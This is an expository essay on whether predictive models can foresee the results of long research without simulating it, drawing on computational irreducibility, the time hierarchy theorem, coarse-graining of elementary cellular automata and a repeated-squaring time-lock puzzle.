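# Can a predictive model know the outcome of long research without simulating it?

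## What it means to know an outcome without simulating the work

A predictive model takes some observations and outputs probabilities for others. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Predicting text well requires a world model, an internal representation of how things work, because what people write depends on what happens around them. People also ask these models questions that nobody has answered yet, including some that would take a research team years. A model might reach the answer by a shorter route than the research, or it might have to do equivalent work, either in the text it writes or in its internal computation. Whether a shorter route exists is partly a question in the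 theory of computation, where researchers have studied the limits of such shortcuts since the 1960s.

Suppose a ten-year research programme will compare three solid electrolytes (the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes), and a funder asks a model which one will last longest. The model could return only a verdict, such as "the second one". It could return an argument, with the measurements, the mechanism of failure and the reasoning that would let another laboratory check the verdict and build on it. Or it could return a transcript, the full record of the ten years, including the contaminated batch and the eighteen months the team lost on a wrong idea.

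The verdict, the argument and the transcript differ enormously in size. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits of information, an argument fills a long paper or several, and a transcript might fill a disk. A model that guesses blindly gets the verdict right one time in three, but nobody arrives at a working argument by luck, although a fluent and worthless one is easy to write. A model could also write a plausible record of ten years in a laboratory without being able to predict the actual record, which would require knowing details such as which batch the technician will contaminate. The funder needs the verdict and probably the argument. A full simulation of the programme would also produce the transcript, even if nobody needed it.

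### Why text predictors raise the question

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues against the common belief that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is the results section of a scientific paper. The author only had to copy a number from an instrument into a sentence a few tokens long, though that number may have taken years of work to obtain. A model has to predict the sentence from the preceding text alone, so it scores better the more it knows about how the experiment would turn out.

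His sharper example is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to produce it. Whoever made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is very hard. Predicting a text can therefore require more ability than producing it.

This argument is right about what perfect prediction would require, but it is a weaker guide to what a model will learn. Yudkowsky granted that GPT models would not learn to factor numbers of any great size, and several replies to the essay argued that the requirements of perfect performance reveal little about where training ends up. The way language models are scored supports those replies. A model's score on a token is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a model that gives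 equal probability to the three electrolytes loses about 1.6 bits on the verdict, once, in a paper of perhaps ten thousand tokens. Training therefore does reward knowing the outcome of research, but only slightly, while better grammar and better guesses about citation style improve the score more and are far easier to learn.

In another reply to Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter wrote that one can, for practical purposes, predict things without simulating them, but that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more closely the predictor's workings must match a simulation. On this view, predicting a transcript would require something closer to simulation than predicting a verdict. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but working out how much of it holds mathematically requires more precise definitions.

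### Simulation, shortcuts and irreducibility

A simulation is a computation whose intermediate states correspond, step by step, to those of the process it predicts. A shortcut reaches the outcome in far fewer steps than the process takes.

Cellular automata show clearly what it means to know an outcome without simulating the work. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells and a rule that produces the next row, in which each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under Rule 158, a single black cell grows into a pattern that Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) describe completely in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. With 1 for black, every even-numbered row repeats the block 1110 and ends in a 1, so row four is 111011101. The odd rows follow a similar formula. Simulating the first million rows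 takes about a trillion cell updates, whereas the formula gives row one million directly and only requires writing down its two million cells. Rule 30 is just as short to define, but nobody knows a comparable formula for it.

"Far fewer" has to mean more than a reduction by a constant factor. Computer scientists measure work in steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. By a standard theorem, for any such machine, another machine can do the same job in a tenth or a thousandth of the steps, plus the time to read the input, by doing more in each step. A shortcut must instead change how the work grows as the problem gets larger, as the formula for Rule 158 does when it replaces n² updates with about 2n.

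The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" for the absence of shortcuts in predicting a system. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he observed that much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts, such as formulas that give a planet's position next century without tracing its orbit day by day. He argued that such a formula works when its calculation is more sophisticated than any the physical system can do. But some systems are universal, meaning that they can run any program given a suitable starting state, so no calculation is more sophisticated than theirs. According to Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through.

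Irreducibility is a separate obstacle from ignorance. Chaos theory had already shown that a forecaster needs precise starting conditions as well as the laws, but irreducibility remains even when the forecaster has both. The battery funder faces both obstacles, because a model may lack facts about the materials and also the steps to work out what those facts imply.

How common irreducibility is remains disputed. Wolfram proposed, but did not prove, that most physical questions are irreducible. The usual objection, repeated in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), is that irreducibility depends on the level of description. Predicting the motion of each air molecule is hopeless, but the pressure of the gas follows from a one-line law. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one in this way, called coarse-graining, works even on some cellular automata that appear irreducible.

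The wording also has a defect. As Zwirn and Delahaye noted, a program could compute a series of values that all differ slightly from the true states, then correct only the last one. It would never pass through the states of the system, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. Their revised definition starts with a function f on the whole numbers, where f(n) might be row n of an automaton. One way to compute f(n) is to list f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), and T(n) is the time that the most efficient listing takes. Another machine approximates the listing if, on the way to the answer, its tape holds a series of data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, from which a fixed program can recover f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on in time that is negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per stage. The function is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it for all n approximates the listing in this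 sense. From this condition on the intermediate steps, Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no machine computes an irreducible function faster than the efficient listing, constant factors aside.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether anything satisfies the definition, but offered Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ as candidates. In a follow-up paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) remarked that one can compute a power such as 3²ⁿ by multiplying 3ⁿ by itself, which skips most of the powers in between. The same method rules out 2ⁿ, because with fast multiplication it takes much less time than writing out all the smaller powers. A process may therefore look as if it needs every step only because people first wrote it down that way. Zwirn also split the concept, calling a function strongly irreducible if every n requires the whole chain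 and irreducible if infinitely many n do. He offered new candidates, also without proof.

### Why no general fast predictor exists

It is hard to prove that a particular computation has no shortcut, but there is a proof that no single method can shortcut every computation. Wolfram explains the intuition that a universal system can imitate any machine built to predict it, so a machine that could always predict faster would have to compute its own result faster than it does.

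Imagine a predictor R. It receives the text of a program p, an input for p and a step limit T, and it reports whether p, started on that input, outputs 1 within T steps. Assume that R is right about every program and always finishes in fewer than T/2 steps. Using R as a component, anyone could write the following program D, whose input is the text of a program p and a limit T:

1. Run R to find out whether p, given this same input, outputs 1 within T steps.
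2. If R reports yes, output 0. If R reports no, output 1.

Since R needs fewer than T/2 steps and reversing its answer takes only a few more, D finishes before the limit whenever T is reasonably large. When D receives its own text as p, it outputs 0 if R predicts that D will output 1, and outputs 1 within the limit if R predicts that it will not. R is wrong either way, so no such predictor exists.

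The contradiction depends on the predictor being fast, so the argument rules out a universal shortcut but not simulation. A slow predictor that ran D for all T steps would correctly report "no output of 1 within T steps", because D contains that predictor and could not finish within the limit.

Mathematicians call this technique diagonalisation, and Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used it in the 1960s to prove the time hierarchy theorem. Write DTIME(f(n)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves in at most a constant times f(n) steps, n being the length of the input. A function f is time-constructible if a machine can write down f(n) marks in roughly f(n) steps, as it can for all the usual functions, such as n² or n log n. The theorem, as Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, a draft chapter of their textbook, state it, runs:

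For time-constructible f and g, DTIME(f(n)) ⊊ DTIME(g(n)) whenever f(n) log f(n) = o(g(n)).

The little-o condition means that f(n) log f(n) divided by g(n) approaches zero as n grows, and the symbol ⊊ means that the first class is contained in the second and is strictly smaller. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not by any method that takes n² steps.

Arora and Barak prove that some problem can be solved in n^1.5 steps but not in time proportional to n, where n is the length of the input. Their program D treats its input x as the description of a machine, simulates that machine on x for n^1.4 steps, and outputs the opposite of its answer, or 0 if it gives none. D runs within n^1.5 steps. Suppose some machine M solved the same problem in cn steps, for a constant c. Simulating M takes a constant times n log n steps, where the logarithm comes from the overhead of running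 one machine on another. For long inputs, this is less than n^1.4. Every machine has arbitrarily long descriptions, since a program can be padded with useless instructions. So on a long enough description of M, D finishes the simulation and outputs the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that M solves the same problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption, so no discovery about algorithms will overturn it. But it is less relevant to the battery programme than it seems.

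The proof concerns the worst case over all programs. Its hard problem is constructed so that fast machines fail on it, but a machine that fails there may still be right about nearly every input. Electrolytes don't degrade in a way designed to make forecasts fail, though a research programme whose staff read the forecast and change their plans comes closer to the proof's construction. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) avoids the difficulty by calling a system irreducible only if, from almost all starting states, predicting t steps ahead takes time at least proportional to t. As the paper notes, it follows directly from this definition that such a system has no general shortcut, but one must still show that a real system meets the definition.

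The theorem also doesn't cover single questions. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for any one answer d, the fastest program is "print d". Complexity theory measures how effort grows over an infinite family of questions, and the funder has asked only one. Nothing in mathematics prevents a model from printing "the second one" and being right. The difficulty is explaining how the correct answer got into the program. Someone may have done the work and published it, training may have done extensive computation in advance (amortisation), or the model may have been lucky.

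Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, take this as a reason to drop complexity classes here. They argue that irreducibility is a property of a single run from a fixed start, and that a class such as DTIME(n²) does not apply to a single run. They are right about the classes, but the program "print d" is as much of a problem for their notion as for any other. Their experiment is more useful. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three internal states and two symbols on 21 inputs each, stopping every run at 1,000 steps. When a machine had not finished on an input, they gave its outputs on other inputs to a program that looks for formulas behind number sequences. For example, given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, the program fills in 15. To check these guesses, they had to run the machines longer. Such a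 guess can take far less computation than the run it replaces, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

The widest gap in the theorem is that it concerns certainty, while predictive models output probabilities. Let R give odds instead of a firm answer, and let D output whatever R considers less likely. R can now answer fifty-fifty and lose one bit. That answer gives no information about the outcome, but it is not badly wrong, so the contradiction disappears. In less adversarial cases, odds that take little computation can be informative. A one-line formula gives a probability of about 1 in 230 that a number picked at random near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, rising to about 1 in 92 if its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. Neither estimate requires testing the number for divisors. Likewise, a forecaster with good judgement about batteries might put 80% on the second electrolyte after an hour's thought, and that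 may be enough to decide whether to pay for the programme.

### Serial work, parallel work and checking

In practice, it also matters whether the steps can happen at once. A thousand person-years of research might consist of a thousand independent measurements, which a large enough staff could finish in a year, or of a chain of experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

Computer scientists model this with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds if you add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in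 polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of n steps, where n is the size of the input. NC contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n, provided that one simple procedure can build the circuit for every n. Every problem in NC is also in P.

Some problems in P seem to require many sequential steps. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by an efficient, highly parallel conversion. The standard example is determining a circuit's output from its description and inputs. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, so every polynomial-time calculation could be done in few parallel steps. Complexity theorists conjecture that this is not the case. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't help prove the conjecture, because it concerns the total number of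 steps, not how they are arranged. A proof that a process is P-complete is therefore good evidence against a parallel shortcut, provided the conjecture holds.

It is also often much easier to check an answer than to find one. In Wolfram's example, anyone can quickly test whether one number divides another, but finding a divisor may require searching a vast number of candidates. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly make up the class NP, and P equals NP if all of them can also be solved quickly. As of late November 2026, nobody had proved whether P equals NP, according to Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026), which reported this while a fleet of AI agents was working on the problem in public. The kind of diagonalisation described above cannot settle the question because, as Arora and Barak explain, an argument that only runs machines and reverses their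 answers would work equally well if every machine could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves some hard problem in one step, and P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs of an algebraic relative of P≠NP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. The result compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is a sum of products, some with a minus sign, and although the sum has an astronomical number of terms, there is a short way to compute it. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. The proofs show that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, except possibly in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0 and the signs make no difference. Two formulas can therefore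 look almost identical when only one of them has a shortcut.

The gap between checking an answer and finding it is widest in mathematical proofs. For decades number theorists tried to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a conjecture about the distribution of primes. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that an internal OpenAI model ruled them out in an eight-page proof in October 2026, and that the Oxford mathematician Ben Green cut the proof to five pages, which an expert can check in hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P≠NP. One theorem seems too little evidence for that, because P and NP concern how the work grows across endless families of problems. The case does show that decades of failed search don't prove a long search was necessary. It also shows the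 value of an argument to someone who distrusts its source, since a bare verdict from the model would have left number theorists about where they were. The battery argument would be harder to check because that takes a laboratory, but researchers who know what to test would not need ten years.

A language model can do only a limited amount of serial work per token. It produces each token by a forward pass, one run of its network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot in parallel, but the pass is no deeper for a hard question than for an easy one. Yudkowsky loosely put the depth at 200 serial steps for GPT-4, and this limit is why long arithmetic without written steps is a revealing test. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, allows more serial steps the longer it runs, because each token becomes input to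 the next pass. A model that must name the best electrolyte in one word can use only what training has stored and what it can work out in a single pass. If it first writes ten thousand tokens, it has ten thousand passes in sequence, and a reader can follow some of the work in the text.

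## Cellular automata: large-scale behaviour predicted from irreducible rules

Elementary cellular automata are about the simplest processes for which one can ask whether the outcome can be predicted without simulating every step. Each new cell is determined by three cells, which can form only eight patterns of 0s and 1s, so a rule is a list of eight outputs. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading that list as a binary number, ordered from the output for 111 down to that for 000. Rule 30, for instance, has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

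| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a new cell is the XOR of the cells above it to the left and right. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Take a cell and call the starting values around it a₋₂, a₋₁, a₀, a₁ and a₂. After one step its left neighbour is a₋₂ ⊕ a₀ and its right neighbour is a₀ ⊕ a₂. After two steps the cell itself is therefore

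(a₋₂ ⊕ a₀) ⊕ (a₀ ⊕ a₂) = a₋₂ ⊕ a₂,

because a₀ appears twice and cancels. Two steps of Rule 90 thus work exactly like one step with neighbours two cells away. Applying the same argument to these double steps gives a formula for four steps, then eight, and so on. After 2^k steps, a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells that lie 2^k places to either side.

Any other number of steps is a sum of powers of two. A million is the sum of seven such powers, so seven jumps cover a million steps. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the final value is the XOR of 128 cells in the starting row. Computing the same bit by running the rule would take about a trillion cell updates. The shortcut is exact and works for every starting row.

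### Rule 110 can run any program

Rule 110 changes a 0 to a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 to a 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that this rule is universal. The proof encodes a Turing machine and its tape in a starting row, with one repeating pattern on the left, another on the right and the data in between.

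Researchers first thought that this construction needed exponential time, so t steps of Rule 110 would carry out only about log t steps of a program, which might have been easy to predict. But Neary and Woods (2006) showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that Rule 110 simulates Turing machines in polynomial time. Predicting t steps of it is therefore P-complete, so a highly parallel shortcut for Rule 110 would give one for every polynomial-time calculation.

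The machine-learning paper *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from universality, that computing a cell in row N requires simulating each step in sequence. The proofs don't establish this. They allow the constant-factor speedups possible for any computation, and perhaps somewhat larger ones that nobody has found.

### Nobody knows whether Rule 30 has a shortcut

Under Rule 30, a new cell is the XOR of the left cell with (centre OR right). If the three cells are p, q and r, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the qr term, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut similar to Rule 90's. If Rule 150 starts from a single 1, the cell next to the centre in row n depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30.

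Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column, which is the column of cells directly below a single starting 1. The questions are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about one group's attempt on the first question.

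The first billion cells look like coin tosses, with 500,025,038 ones. Diagonal lines of cells repeat at both edges of the pattern, but the periods become enormous towards the middle. The 54th diagonal from the right edge repeats only every 4,194,304 rows.

Condrey (September 2026) proved some partial results in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*. If the starting row has a finite number of 1s, and at least one, no column ever settles permanently on 0 or on 1. To hold a column at 0 for ever, the starting row would need 1s arbitrarily far to the left. If all the 1s lie within w cells of the centre, the centre column can keep its initial value for at most w + 2 rows. Under Rule 90, by contrast, the centre column can stay 0 for ever, because a starting row with a 1 on either side of the centre produces two halves that mirror each other. Condrey's theorem excludes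 only repetition with period one, and period two is unresolved.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that one kind of shortcut for Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 internal states. The shortcut is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads n in binary, starting from the last digit, and outputs the nth cell of the centre column in about log n steps. The formula for Rule 150 works this way. The result rules out smaller machines of this type for Rule 30, but no other kind of program.

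The answer to Wolfram's third prize question could also be yes even if a much faster method exists. Running the rule to row n takes about n² updates, and a yes would still allow a method that takes n steps, which is a million times fewer at row one million. Wolfram expects that someone can improve on n², because many two-dimensional patches of cells never occur under Rule 30. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) also treats any improvement on n² as interesting, and does not prove that computing a single cell must take a lot of work.

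Yet the share of 1s in Rule 30 can be predicted immediately if every starting cell is a fair coin toss. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that each later cell is then 1 with probability exactly one half. The paper's proof relies on a false lemma, that a fair coin XORed with any other bit stays fair even if that bit depends on the coin. (A coin XORed with itself always gives 0.) The result still holds because the left cell is independent of the other two, which makes the new cell fair, and the whole new row is random in the same way as the old one. A forecaster therefore knows what share of 1s to expect in row one million of a random pattern, but learns nothing about row one million of the centre column.

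### Run then simplify, or simplify then run

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a complicated automaton could have a simpler one hidden in its large-scale behaviour. Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single symbol. Let F be one step of the original rule, C the replacement of blocks by symbols, and G one step of a candidate simpler rule. The simpler rule is a valid coarse-graining if, for every starting row a,

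C(Fᴺ(a)) = G(C(a)).

Running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the simple rule for one step. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so after N steps a block depends only on its old contents and those of the two neighbouring blocks. The condition holds exactly for every row, including each row the rule produces, so errors never accumulate the way they do in a weather model.

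A coarse-graining fails when two situations look identical after simplification but lead to different simplified results. In Rule 90, for example, each two-cell block becomes, after two steps, the cell-by-cell XOR of the blocks to its left and right. Suppose C replaces 11 with 1 and every other block with 0. If the left and right blocks are 10 and 01, C turns them into 0 and 0, just as it does 00 and 00. But 10 and 01 combine to 11, which C turns into 1. The blocks 00 and 00 combine to 00, which C turns into 0, so no simplified rule G can give the right result for both pairs.

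If C instead replaces each block with the XOR of its two cells, each block's new symbol is always the XOR of the symbols of the two neighbouring blocks, which is Rule 90 again. Whether a process has a simple large-scale description therefore depends on which large-scale features one chooses.

### Rule 146 worked by hand

Rule 146 produces a disordered pattern and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells, then replaced each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0. They found that the blocks follow Rule 128, a very simple rule in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

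One can check this by hand by considering three adjacent new cells that are all 1 and the five cells above them. Under Rule 146, a new cell is 1 only when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001.

If the first three of the five cells are 111, then the second, third and fourth cells begin with 11. The only permitted pattern that begins with 11 is 111, so the fourth cell is 1. By the same reasoning, the fifth is 1.

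If the first three cells are 100, the middle three begin with 00 and must be 001. The last three then begin with 01, but no permitted pattern starts with 01. If the first three are 001, the middle three begin with 01, which fails for the same reason. So only five adjacent 1s can produce three adjacent 1s.

Five adjacent 1s contain three overlapping groups of three, and each group needs five 1s in the row above, so together they need seven. By the same argument, those seven need nine. Conversely, nine adjacent 1s always leave seven, then five, then three, because 111 gives 1. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps if and only if the nine cells in it and the blocks on either side were all 1s at the start, which is Rule 128 applied to blocks.

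Rule 128 also has an obvious shortcut, since a cell is 1 after t steps only if every cell within t places was 1 at the start. So a solid run of 1,001 ones under Rule 146 will shrink to exactly three after 499 steps, whatever surrounds it, and a forecaster can know that without computing the disorder on either side.

The forecast's usefulness depends on the starting row. If the cells are random, a given block is all 1s after three steps with probability 1 in 512, and after thirty steps with probability of about 1 in 9 quintillion. The forecast soon becomes 0 for almost every block, which is correct but gives no information about the disorder that by then fills nearly the whole row. Where the long runs of 1s have disappeared, Rule 146 behaves exactly like Rule 18, which differs from it only in the output for 111. The coarse description therefore predicts when the large solid regions disappear,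 but not what replaces them.

### What the survey found

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules and succeeded with 240. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 exchanged. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. There are 65,534 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block of four cells, excluding the two that give every block the same symbol, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

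In each of the 16 exceptions, flipping one particular outer neighbour always flips the new cell. Every pattern therefore has a possible predecessor and can appear at any time, which rules out the easiest kind of coarse-graining. This property doesn't rule out every kind, since Rule 90 shares it and can still be coarse-grained to itself.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it combines very different kinds of simplification. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish discarding irrelevant detail from discarding relevant detail. A difference between two blocks is irrelevant if it never affects what happens later. With blocks of six cells, for example, two of Rule 110's 64 possible blocks always lead to the same future, so one symbol can stand for both. The result is a new automaton with 63 symbols, which is as hard to predict as Rule 110. Larger blocks allow more mergers, 463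 out of 2,048 with blocks of eleven, but all these mergers reduce the work only by a constant factor.

A difference is relevant if it changes the future but the simplification hides the change. The reduction of Rule 146 to Rule 128 hides such differences. If one block in the starting row is replaced with another, neither of them 111, the two patterns can grow apart without limit while the simplified rows stay identical. Getting from a complex rule to a simple one requires discarding relevant detail, so one can no longer reconstruct the actual course of events. Similarly, a predictor that skips most of the research shouldn't be expected to reproduce its steps.

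### A correct prediction can be worthless

Rule 110 is the only elementary rule, up to symmetry, that researchers have proved universal, which makes it an important test of whether a complex rule can have a predictable coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld found one by replacing each block of five cells with 1 if it was 01010 and with 0 otherwise. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row of Rule 110 but never afterwards, because no row of seven cells produces it, so after five steps every symbol is 0 and stays 0. The simplified automaton is Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 in one step.

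This reduction satisfies the condition exactly, but it is trivial. It correctly predicts that a certain short sequence will always be absent, which does not help someone running a program on Rule 110 predict the program's output. An irreducible system can therefore have a predictable description that leaves out everything people wanted to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded this, and added that any irreversible system will have states it cannot return to.

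They offered two better examples. In one, each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The combined system is irreducible, but ignoring the letters leaves Rule 128, which is easy to predict. This prediction has some content, but only because the digits never depended on the letters.

Albert and Culik designed the other example, a universal automaton with 14 symbols whose rule table leaves some entries unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in those entries so that the cell keeps its present symbol, then mapped each block of two cells to one of four symbols. Nothing changes in the resulting automaton, and it correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original. An observer can use it to predict where those structures will be, but not the computation around them.

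Israeli and Goldenfeld also argued that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The table that describes how blocks evolve becomes huge as the blocks grow, but it contains no more information than the short rule that generates it. Such regular tables are easier to simplify than random ones. With blocks of two, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two-symbol rules, but only about one in 16 million random four-symbol rules. They supported the argument with experiments, not a proof, and their evidence includes reductions to Rule 0. Even if the argument is right, the simpler description may not be informative, and some individual rules may have no coarse-graining at any scale.

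### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

The philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman used irreducibility to explain emergence, the appearance of large-scale properties that seem impossible to predict from a system's parts. A formula gives a pendulum's position at any time, but predicting the position of a ball in a pinball machine seems to require following every bounce. On their account, the need to follow every step is a fact about the system and would hold for any observer, however clever.

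Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility does not establish unpredictability under any of its definitions. If it means that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, different algorithms may still decide large groups of cases. If it means that no algorithm scales better than simulation, one that scales poorly may still be faster over short periods. If it means that exact prediction is intractable, a fast approximation may be good enough. Irreducibility only rules out predictions that cover every case, extend indefinitely into the future or have perfect precision. Science never achieves such predictions anyway, so by that standard every natural process would count as unpredictable.

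The argument depends on treating prediction as a matter of degree, which Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates with the Brier score. The score is calculated by squaring the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), adding up the squares for each forecast, and averaging the totals over all forecasts. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. A weather forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 by always claiming 60% confidence, but 0.66 by always claiming 90%.

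The objection is logically sound, because a proof that there is no shortcut to the exact state does not show whether predicting some feature of it with 80% confidence takes little computation. Similarly, Beckage (2012) counts forests among the irreducible systems, which no simplified model can capture without losing information, but denies that these systems must all be equally unpredictable.

But the paper understates the case for Wolfram. It claims that irreducibility, however defined, disappears under coarse-graining. This claim relies on Israeli and Goldenfeld, and the paper's example is their reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0. The more detailed coarse-grainings of Rule 110 are no easier to predict than the original, and nobody has found any coarse-graining of Rule 30. Wolfram had also anticipated part of the objection. *A New Kind of Science* accepts that irreducible systems can have some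 "superficial reducibility", and Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes an earlier paper in which Wolfram limited a claim about automata to arbitrary precision and large times.

The point about short periods is weak as well. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example compares methods of counting bacteria that double every generation. One adds the new bacteria one at a time, and another doubles the total but does unnecessary work at each step. The first is faster only up to about ten generations, so a difference in scaling can matter even over fairly short periods.

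The centre column of Rule 30 is Wolfram's strongest case. Each cell is a single bit, so a forecaster can't give a coarser answer and can only be less confident. Always saying fifty-fifty gives a Brier score of 0.50, and nobody knows a quick method that does better. Wolfram tried many statistical tests and a neural network without success, and his company's software used Rule 30 for years to generate random numbers. This doesn't prove that a slight advantage is impossible, but knowing that partial prediction is possible in general doesn't provide a way to do it for this column.

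Finding a useful simplification can take a lot of work. Rule 128 is easy to run once someone knows which feature of Rule 146 to keep, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for that feature among many alternatives, and the number of alternatives grows very quickly with the size of the blocks. For a harder system, finding the right description might be most of the research.

### Which research questions survive coarse-graining

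These results suggest testing any question put to a predictor of research by checking whether its answer depends on the details that make the full process hard to follow.

Anyone predicting the transcript of the battery programme has to account for the order of the experiments, the contaminated batch and the eighteen months spent on a wrong idea, because each changes what happens next. The verdict on the best electrolyte should depend on these details much less. If several laboratories with different staff and different accidents would reach the same ranking, a predictor can ignore the laboratories and focus on the materials. It can't do so if the question is which team will publish first, or in what year, because those answers may depend on a single bad batch.

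The same test applies to the materials. If composition, temperature and charging rate largely determine how long an electrolyte lasts, a model that tracks only those three quantities may be enough to predict its lifetime. But if microscopic cracks cause two cells that match on all three to fail at very different times, the model can't predict how long a particular cell will last, although it might still predict the average over a thousand cells.

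The answer also has to be useful. "Some electrolytes will last longer than others" stays true under any amount of coarse-graining, but it is about as uninformative as the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0.

Agreement between research teams is not enough to show that a shortcut exists. A hundred teams that each computed the ten-billionth cell of Rule 30's centre column would all report the same bit, however they worked. A predictor could ignore the teams but would still have to do the entire computation, unless someone finds a shortcut for Rule 30.

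## Repeated squaring: a calculation built to have no public shortcut

Nobody knows whether Rule 30 has a shortcut, but cryptographers have built a calculation with a shortcut that only its creator can use. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. For example, a bidder could seal a bid until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

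The puzzle needs a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another. A short password would not work, because someone with a thousand computers could divide up the possible passwords and finish about a thousand times sooner. Rivest and colleagues chose repeated squaring modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. "Modulo n" (or "mod n") means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The solver starts with 2 and, t times in a row, squares the current number and keeps the remainder. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is 2^(2^t) mod n. The puzzle's creator uses this number to disguise the key to the message, then publishes n, t and the disguised key.

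### Ten squarings worked both ways

Take n = 253, which is 11 × 23, and t = 10. Someone who knows only n has to square ten times:

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

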